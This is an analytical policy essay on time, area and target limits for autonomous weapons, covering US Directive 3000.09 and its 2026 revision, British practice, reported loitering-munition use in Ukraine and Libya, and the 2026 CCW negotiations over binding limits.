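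A weapons control order has three levels. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The self-defence exception weakens these limits when a machine identifies the threat. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was coming at them, so a stricter order would probably not have stopped them.

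The levels would be much too broad for munitions that search for tanks. "Weapons free" may be reasonable in airspace that a headquarters has closed to civilian aircraft, but on a road it would allow attacks on any vehicle that the software did not recognize as friendly.

Kill boxes are closer to the example. American and allied forces often draw them on a shared grid whose smallest cells measure five minutes of latitude by five minutes of longitude. That is about 9 km from north to south, so the commander's box is close to a standard size. Inside a kill box, pilots may attack without first coordinating with the headquarters that set it up, but they must still identify each target and follow the rules of engagement. If a commander used a kill box as the area limit for the munitions, they would have to rely on the target profile for the checks that the rules assign to the pilot.

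Allied air forces usually plan in 24-hour cycles, and their airspace orders state when each zone is in force. These times are set mainly to keep friendly aircraft and shells apart, so they have little to do with how soon civilians might return to a target area. Rules of engagement often stay in force until someone changes them. An order can therefore remain valid long after the facts behind a particular attack have changed.

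The custom that lower commanders may tighten an order but not loosen it would work well for autonomous weapons. An officer at the video link could end the attack early without asking permission, but would need approval from whoever set the original period to extend it.

### The American test for time and area

The best-known national policy, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lets the commander decide the length and area of an attack but requires the weapon to keep to them. Testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

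Obtaining more input resembles renewing the authorization, but the directive doesn't specify what the operator must know before giving that input. An operator who pressed a button without looking at new pictures would seem to satisfy the wording. If the enemy has jammed the link, the operator cannot give input, and the munitions have to stop.

The directive also requires those who authorize or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The orders in the table therefore still apply, and any of them could be stricter than the limits engineers tested.

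A separate review comes closer to limiting targets and places. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. A modified version needs new approval if its intended targets or operating environment differ substantially from those they approved. For example, if they approved the munitions for hunting tanks in open country, a version meant to hunt lorries in towns should need their approval again.

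Supervised weapons that fire at objects do not need this senior review if they defend a base or a crewed platform against urgent or massed attacks. This exemption fits the Phalanx, and its conditions resemble the ICRC's limits. But the directive's term for these objects, "materiel targets", includes civilian models of boats and vehicles as well as military objectives by nature, and people may be aboard. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, and it does not require the defence to be local. An uncrewed boat on a long patrol could therefore move its engagement zone through hundreds of kilometres of busy water without senior review.

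The directive also does not apply to mines, the weapons that armed forces have used with the least restraint. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The administration must now notify Congress of any waiver.

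The same briefing explains that American policy permits autonomous weapons if they pass the reviews, although it is commonly believed to prohibit them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorize any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has revealed little about which weapons went through the process. The public does not know whether the reviews have ever narrowed a weapon's targets or area, though the defence committees in Congress may, because Congress is supposed to receive an annual report on approvals and deployments until 2029.

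### The revision ordered in June 2026

The 2023 version of the directive was still current when the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing in March 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle.

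No updated text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may not have published the result. It must tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so the committees should know which of these happened.

The memorandum does not mention limits on time, area or targets. It calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for controllable systems, meaning that someone can monitor what they do and take corrective action. The Pentagon could keep the time-and-area test word for word and still make weapons easier to field, for instance by exempting more of them from senior review. Annual revision could also tighten the requirements if tests or accidents showed that the existing ones were too weak.

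Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also raised the possibility that an adversary could deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon so that the country hosting American forces would restrict their bases or flights. A tight area limit would reduce this danger, because an enemy can't trick a munition into striking a village in the host country that the munition can't reach.

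Congress may put parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or terminate its operation. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although that year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two thirds.

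The military is preparing to use many more uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable for a new command, and reports on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027, and its mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces rapidly and at low cost. The reported milestones cover the choice of a commander, career paths and legal authorities. None deals specifically with limits on use, but such limits could still appear in the guidance that the project was due to send the armed forces on 4 December.

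### British standards and the Brimstone missile

The British standard, from a defence ministry publication of November 2024, is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. The ministry's wider policy aims for meaningful human control through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The American test is more specific, since none of these phrases mentions time, area or type of target. But British policy has accepted since 2022 that humans can be involved by setting operating parameters in advance, as well as by supervising in real time.

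Brimstone, a British missile from 2005, shows more clearly how such parameters work. It uses its own radar to find armoured vehicles. The aircraft's crew can program it to start searching only beyond a chosen line, and to destroy itself if it finds nothing. In Afghanistan the enemy had no tanks and civilians were often nearby, so the Royal Air Force bought a version that could also follow a laser, which let a person choose the exact target. In Libya in September 2011, two aircraft reportedly fired a salvo of the older missiles at about 30 military vehicles in open desert and destroyed seven or eight.

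The crews in Libya had chosen the group of vehicles, so American policy would class the missile as semi-autonomous in that attack. The air force let the missiles choose among vehicles where there was little else to hit, and had a person choose the target elsewhere. No treaty required it to do this, which supports the case for leaving the limits to commanders. But its aircraft could linger safely overhead and nobody was jamming its laser, and many forces now have neither advantage.

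### Weapons that search for targets in current wars

The evidence from Ukraine and other recent wars is much weaker than the publicity suggests. Just Security's article collects the best-known cases, but most of the information comes from manufacturers, intelligence services or the forces involved.

| Weapon | What it can reportedly do | Reported use | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U, Russia | Select and attack targets without a radio link | Against Ukraine from February 2025 | Possibly none after launch |
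| Kargu-2, Turkey | Attack without a data link, according to a UN report | Against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya | Disputed. The maker, STM, says an operator carries out precision strikes |
| Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb | Keep flying and recognize targets after losing the link | Against Russian airfields in June 2025 | Operators chose the final target groups |
| Altius 600 and 700, United States | Recognize and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, according to the maker, Anduril | In the field, with no strikes described | The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator decides on each attack |

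The V2U, a Russian drone, is the clearest candidate for an autonomous weapon that has searched for targets in the current war in Ukraine. The claim that it has done so comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which had wreckage to examine but also an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Wreckage can show that a drone had the cameras and processors to find targets by itself, but it is much less reliable evidence of whether the drone did so on a given flight or someone had already picked the target.

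Anduril's statement about the Altius is also a claim by the maker, although it suggests more human control than the drone technically needs. A software setting or a line in an operating procedure may be all that keeps the weapon from choosing its own targets, and a force could remove either in an afternoon if jamming became severe.

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked parked aircraft on military airfields, which satisfied most of the proposed limits. The targets were military by nature and in known places, with few civilians nearby. Much of the AI on Ukrainian drones reportedly guides the drone to a target picked by a pilot, taking over for the last stretch, where jamming is worst. Drones that work this way fall outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons.

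There seem to be no reliable figures for how long the V2U or the Kargu-2 searched in combat, or over how large an area. Manufacturers advertise flying times of about 30 minutes for the Kargu-2, at least 40 minutes for the American Switchblade 600, and up to nine hours for newer versions of the Harpy. A munition that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 500 metres wide can search 25 km² in 30 minutes and 450 km² in nine hours. In the earlier model, the chance that at least one of the three facts no longer holds rises from about 5% after 30 minutes to about 63% after nine hours.

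Battery life has so far imposed a fairly strict time limit on small drones. Short operations are therefore weak evidence of restraint, because commanders may have had no drones that could fly longer. As endurance grows, commanders will need to set the limit themselves.

Just Security also describes a hypothetical case in which a force could avoid the American review. A brigade sends a swarm after a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, so it has to search for them one by one. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous, and does not need senior review, if it attacks only a specific group that an operator has selected.

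At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so each could be anywhere in a circle of 314 km², more than three times the size of the box in the running example. The swarm has no obvious way to tell the original tanks from others of the same model. In practice, it would search for any tank in the area, although the operator's selection would still formally make it semi-autonomous. The Pentagon could close this gap by treating a group as selected only while the weapon or an observer can track it.

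### Whether practice is moving away from the limits

The ICRC now expects several trends to erode the existing limits, including AI in targeting, the use of swarms and loitering munitions for attack, and a wider range of targets. It presents these as trends in interest and investment, and its sources include policy briefings and an investment firm's commentary. These sources are good evidence of what forces want to buy, but weaker evidence of how forces will use it.

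The move away from constant supervision is better documented than the move towards new types of target. Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to build drones that can keep working after losing the link to their operators, as the drones in Operation Spiderweb could. The Kargu-2 is the only weapon in the table that reportedly targeted people, and its maker disputes that it chose them. So the ICRC's warning seems well founded as a forecast, but there is not enough public evidence to say that most armed forces have already abandoned the limits.

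Decades of ship defence have shown that a force can restrict a weapon to narrow target types and a small area and still rely on it to save the crew's lives. These restrictions take away almost none of the weapon's usefulness, because a ship's defensive gun cannot reach beyond a mile or so anyway. In an attack on tanks, however, a commander who shrinks the search area from 100 km² to 4 km² may let most of them escape. The Harpy and Brimstone are more useful precedents for attacks, since both search for distinctive military targets within a set area. But neither shows that an army could accept the same limits against an enemy who travels through towns in pickup trucks.

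Outsiders also cannot tell how well the existing limits have protected civilians, because armed forces rarely publish their near misses. The Senate committee's draft would require a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the record included the time and place of each event, analysts could see whether errors became more common late in a flight or near the edge of the authorized area.

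## Negotiating whether the limits should be binding

Governments agreed in 2023 that they should limit autonomous weapons by type of target, duration and scope of operation, but they have never agreed to make such limits legally binding. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty that most of the others want. In September 2026 their expert group adopted a set of elements for a future instrument, after some of the most specific limits had been removed from the drafts. In November the parties gave the group until 2028 and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

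### From a recommendation to a draft

In 2021 the ICRC proposed making its limits binding law. The expert group's 2023 report contained a weaker version. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the report recommended that states restrict which targets the weapons may engage, how long they may operate and how broad each operation may be. No government blocked the report, including those that now oppose a treaty. Since then, governments have disagreed less about whether limits are useful than about how detailed they should be and whether a state that ignores them breaks the law.

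Later in 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument can be a binding treaty or a non-binding political declaration, so the negotiators had to argue over the wording without knowing whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the first rolling text at the group's second session in 2024 and kept revising it until September 2026.

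The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS had limits in two places. Under paragraph 7(B), states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". The scale covered the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Under paragraph 7(E), states should also limit the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to "military objects".

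In paragraph 7(B), the limits are a means of controlling the effects. A government that thought it could predict the effects of a six-hour search might argue that it need not shorten the search. Paragraph 7(E) was stricter because it called for the limits themselves, but it was loosely worded. The ICRC cites it as an example of a restriction to military objectives by nature, while another lawyer could read "military objects" to include a civilian truck while it carries soldiers.

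The word "should" makes all of this a recommendation. "Must" or "shall" would express a duty. The December draft used "must" elsewhere, such as for individual accountability. A state that ignored a "should" might face criticism from other states, but it would not have broken the rule.

The word "should" makes the listed measures optional. "Inter alia", which follows it and introduces the list, means "among other things". It allows states to take further measures but doesn't by itself allow them to skip the listed ones. A law that requires drivers to carry, inter alia, a warning triangle still requires the triangle. Paragraph 8 added that the measures "must be taken into account" in design, development and use, so even in a binding text an engineer would have had to consider a timer but could have decided against one.

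### What survived in September 2026

The chair's draft of the final report, circulated in July 2026, no longer contained paragraph 7(E) but kept the four limits of 7(B) in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, urged states to keep the four limits and to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form.

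By then the chair had proposed deleting the reference to the number of engagements. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained in the morning session that states disagreed on whether they needed it when the paragraph already limited the scale of the operation. Türkiye supported the deletion because it considers it impractical to fix such a number in advance when several platforms attack together. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, could not see how a system with an unlimited number of engagements would be lawful. In the afternoon, according to the transcript, Norway asked to restore the reference. Norway regards limiting how many engagements can occur before some kind of reauthorization as a practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended.

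The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he described one of its measures as essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarification to make it operational. This was probably the measure on target types, duration and scope, and his comparison with the 2023 report suggests that the measure no longer included the number of engagements. But delegations kept negotiating until the evening of 4 September, much of the time in informal meetings.

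At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Panama regretted the loss of some measures on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France said the missing elements included limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Türkiye was still interpreting a provision on mission parameters shortly before the adoption, so negotiators may have cut or weakened it in the last hours.

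Some practical measures for putting control and human judgment into effect remained. The chair and Italy both mentioned them, but neither quoted them. The table combines these statements with the earlier drafts, and its last column is an inference. Lawyers who need the exact words can find them in the final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

| Limit | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
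|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Yes, and only "military objects" | Yes, without that restriction | Probably, in general terms |
| Duration | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Area | Geographical scope and "a defined perimeter" | Geographical scope | Probably, without the perimeter |
| Number of engagements | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The limits also depend on which weapons the report covers. According to Aurel Sari's post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), paragraph 25 covers combinations of weapons and components that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The drafts exempted systems for which the personnel had determined a specific target or group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record just before the adoption that a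 specific group would include a particular formation that the personnel have identified, but not a class of targets from which the system chooses. The loitering munitions in the running example would therefore be covered.

The exemption still matters for time limits. Brazil wanted it to apply only if the personnel had also determined the circumstances of the attack. Otherwise, it argued, states could exclude a weapon merely because someone had named a target, even if nobody could foresee the conditions of the strike. Israel opposed an earlier wording, "the moment of engagement", arguing that the human has already made the critical judgment by choosing the target. China thought this wording would cover old weapons that are triggered passively. The understanding that the chair recorded does not mention timing. The gap in the American directive could therefore reappear, because a commander might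 argue that a swarm sent after tanks seen 20 minutes earlier is exempt.

### What the ICRC asked for in August

In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027, but considered it seriously incomplete without two further provisions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because police forces and armed groups might acquire them. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC feared that without such additions the text would merely restate existing law.

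The two requests were compatible as long as states treated the July draft as a minimum. But negotiators who need consensus can also remove text, and the ICRC had warned that the level of detail in the measures "must not be lost". Compared with what the ICRC asked for, the outcome was worse on target types and probably on the number of engagements, but better on procedure, since the expert group adopted a substantive report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress states had made but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

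On 1 September the ICRC also told the group that it reads all of the measures as required for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary from case to case. It added that the word "can" already softens the measures on scale and deactivation, so that users must be able to do these things but need not always do them. This seems to concede too much, because a munition with a timer that nobody ever sets would satisfy a rule that requires only the ability to limit duration.

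### Obligations, tools or examples

The United States objects to making control and judgment legal standards. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the group that both are components of compliance with IHL, and that it could not support a standard requiring a set of measures. It was willing to explain how people exercise judgment and to describe measures that help them apply the rules on attacks. It also pointed out that forces have built automated controls into weapons for decades.

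Other governments resist binding limits more strongly. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of human control. Israel considers existing international humanitarian law sufficient and wanted the phrase "can include, where appropriate" to introduce the measures. Canada, which is less opposed to the text, said the measures are neither existing nor cumulative obligations.

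Türkiye said that human control is not yet a rule of customary law, because custom requires consistent practice and a belief among states that they are legally bound to follow it. It asked the group to restore a sentence stating that control need not be constant and direct. The ICRC agrees that the law does not necessarily demand direct control of the weapon, only of its effects, and Norway and Stop Killer Robots do not ask for constant direct control either. The sides are therefore closer on this point than they appear from their speeches. Their broader positions are harder to reconcile, because Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

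Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" could turn essential safeguards into options, and Pakistan objected to a menu from which states pick what is convenient. In August the chair avoided both "must" and "should" and just stated what the measures include. Norway called this clever because the sentence "neither states that the elements are mandatory nor that they are optional". Pakistan was prepared to accept it for the time being. The wording made consensus easier by leaving the measures' legal force to a later negotiation.

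Under the August proposal, humans would exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will comply with the law. The United States and Israel objected that the law does not require a specific determination of this kind, and the United States doubted that it is always practical. Norway and Pakistan instead feared that the determination alone would be enough. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act.

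In the running example, a commander might study the road all morning and then launch munitions with no timer and no radio link. That commander has taken care but cannot limit what the munitions do after launch. A timer or a boundary in the software provides some control even when the enemy jams the link. This is probably the best reason to list time and area limits separately instead of relying on a general duty to judge well.

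### The case for binding limits

With a binding rule, engineers would know what to build. A timer, a navigation boundary and a strike counter are much easier to include in a new munition than to add to thousands in storage, and manufacturers now have to guess which of these features their customers will want in ten years. If every party to a treaty had to be able to limit duration, area and number of strikes, manufacturers could make all three features standard, and buyers with weak policies of their own would get them too.

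Common limits would also give states shared expectations. Austria fears "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Currently, two allied officers may disagree about when an attack begins, whether to weigh several strikes together and how much certainty the attacker needs. They could apply a time limit without resolving these disputes, because both can tell whether a munition stopped after two hours even if they disagree about when the attack began.

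The argument from timing is perhaps the strongest. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC appealed to states on 25 August 2026 to act before these weapons "proliferated beyond control". Once armies have bought large stocks and trained to rely on long searches, a limit will require them to give up much more than it would today. Türkiye's point about custom supports this. If practice is still forming, states can still influence it, whereas a decade of unrestricted use might persuade many of them that the law permits such use.

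The absence of a customary rule also does not mean that states should not create a rule by treaty. The United States and Türkiye may be right about current law, but a treaty would change the law for the states that join it. Opponents need to show that the change would do harm or achieve little.

The ICRC argues that existing law already requires control over a weapon's effects. This makes its case for a new rule slightly harder to make, because sceptics can ask why states should negotiate the same requirement again. But a specific rule can be useful even where a general duty exists, just as speed limits are useful even though drivers already have to drive safely. The objection doesn't apply to the restriction to military objectives by nature, where the ICRC openly asks for more than current law requires.

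### The case for discretion

Existing law already prohibits the worst launches. The December draft repeated that nobody may use these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. A commander who sends munitions over a busy road for six hours without knowing who uses it would break that rule, with or without a cap. A fixed cap would therefore only prohibit launches that would otherwise be lawful. Its supporters have to justify it as a protection against commanders' misjudgments, and accept that it will sometimes block launches that commanders have judged correctly.

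Fixed values are especially hard to defend because contexts differ. In the traffic model used earlier, a worldwide maximum of 4 km² and 30 minutes would allow the risky search in the city but forbid the much safer two-hour search of 100 km² of open sea. Drafters could set different values for different surroundings, but they would then have to define every category, from cities to busy shipping lanes.

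India told the preparatory meeting that states "inhabit different security realities" and opposed stigmatizing the technology. A country that expects a larger neighbour's tanks to cross the border under heavy jamming has more to lose from a short time limit than a country surrounded by friendly states. It may also doubt that the neighbour would respect the limit.

Rigid limits might push forces towards less precise weapons. If a treaty rules out autonomous munitions for an attack, an artillery barrage may be the least harmful means left, and it may still be lawful.

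How serious this is depends on what commanders would do instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that an autonomous attack would kill one civilian on average, an artillery barrage four, and an attack by a remotely piloted drone 0.5. If a treaty forbids the autonomous attack, and commanders use the drone half the time, artillery 30% of the time and otherwise call off the attack, the average rises to 1.45 deaths (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 4). If they still use the drone half the time but artillery only 10% of the time, the average falls to 0.65, and the break-even point for artillery use is just under 19%.

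Nobody seems to have collected data on what commanders would choose. The danger is probably greatest where jamming rules out the drone and where giving up the attack would leave soldiers exposed to the tanks. In quieter conditions the drone is usually available, and the objection is much weaker.

### A duty to set limits

States could take a middle course between fixed values and full discretion by agreeing that every authorization must limit target types, duration, area and number of strikes, while letting the commander choose the values for each operation. The ICRC's reading of the measures comes close to this. Commanders could then set different values for a city and the open sea. Engineers would also have a clear task, because they can build a timer without knowing what period a commander will enter.

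The United States would probably still object, because the duty to set limits would turn a list of measures into a standard. But its own directive already requires weapons to keep to the time and area that commanders intend, so the main added burden on American commanders would be stating those intentions before each attack. The duty would be a bigger change for Russia, which wants states to choose the form of control as well as the values of the limits.

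If a rule required commanders to set limits but left the values to them, a commander could comply by authorizing a weapon to operate for 24 hours over an entire province. Drafters could address this by tying the values to a purpose, for example by requiring a period short enough for the facts supporting the authorization to remain reliable. They could also add default values that only a more senior officer may exceed. Switzerland has said that it is open to combining legally binding and politically binding elements. A treaty could then contain the duty to set limits, and a political document could contain the defaults, which governments could revise as weapons change and experience grows.

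Busy officers may treat defaults as the normal setting even where they are too permissive. A default of 30 minutes would be far too long for the heavy fighting in the earlier model, where the limit was about three minutes. But a commander who wants two hours would have to ask someone, and the request might lead to a second look at the pictures of the road.

### Checking a rule that has no numbers

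Suppose a munition hits a bus three hours after launch. What an investigator can establish depends on the form of the rule.

| Form of the rule | What the investigator asks | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | Was three hours over the maximum? | The times of launch and strike |
| Duty to set limits | Did the commander set a limit, and did the munition keep to it? | The order and the munition's settings as well |
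| Discretion under existing law | Was the launch reasonable, given what the commander knew? | The intelligence, the advice and the commander's reasons as well |

Under a fixed maximum, outsiders might detect a violation on their own, for instance from two videos with reliable times. Under the other forms of limit, which set no number, they need documents from the army they suspect. Proportionality already raises this problem because it has no number either, but courts and investigators can still apply it when the evidence is good enough.

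A duty to set limits can be partly checked even if the rule gives no numbers, provided that someone keeps the records and lets others see them. An authorization with no time limit would be a clear breach, and so would a munition that kept searching after its limit had passed. Judgment would be needed only to decide whether the commander chose a sensible limit.

The adopted report probably does little to ensure compliance with the limits. The December draft called for effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents, but the chair later shortened that paragraph to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. An army would mostly be investigating its own conduct, which is useful if its investigators are independent of the commanders but gives other states little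 assurance.

India and the United States have both proposed that governments exchange information about how they apply the rules. The exchanges would be voluntary, but states could use them to publish their default time and area limits for each type of weapon, which would reveal little about any particular operation. Other governments could then see if a force had raised its limit on searches from half an hour to nine hours.

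### The decision of November 2026

The expert group had recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate, and France was willing to accept one. By September more than 70 states supported negotiations based on the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research, up from 42 in a joint statement a year earlier. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for several more years, more meeting time and subgroups on legal and technical questions.

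The conference gave the group two more years to draw up rules but did not start treaty negotiations. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site, dates the decision to 20 November, while The Science Diplomat gives 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The two-year deadline is a partial success for those who want a treaty, since it is much shorter than the US proposal and does not rule out a treaty.

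Whether the text will be legally binding now depends on what the group recommends by 2028. That recommendation presumably needs consensus too, so the governments that blocked a treaty mandate in November could block one again. Panama had doubted beforehand that more discussion without a negotiating mandate would be worth the cost, and suggested limiting meetings to five days if the old arrangement continued.

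States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would no longer need Russian or American consent and could restore the perimeter, the restriction to military objectives by nature and the limit on the number of engagements. But Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa all warned in September against moving the issue out of the CCW or splitting it between forums. South Africa's warning matters most to treaty supporters because South Africa itself wants a negotiating mandate. A separate treaty might contain much better limits but not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons on a large scale.
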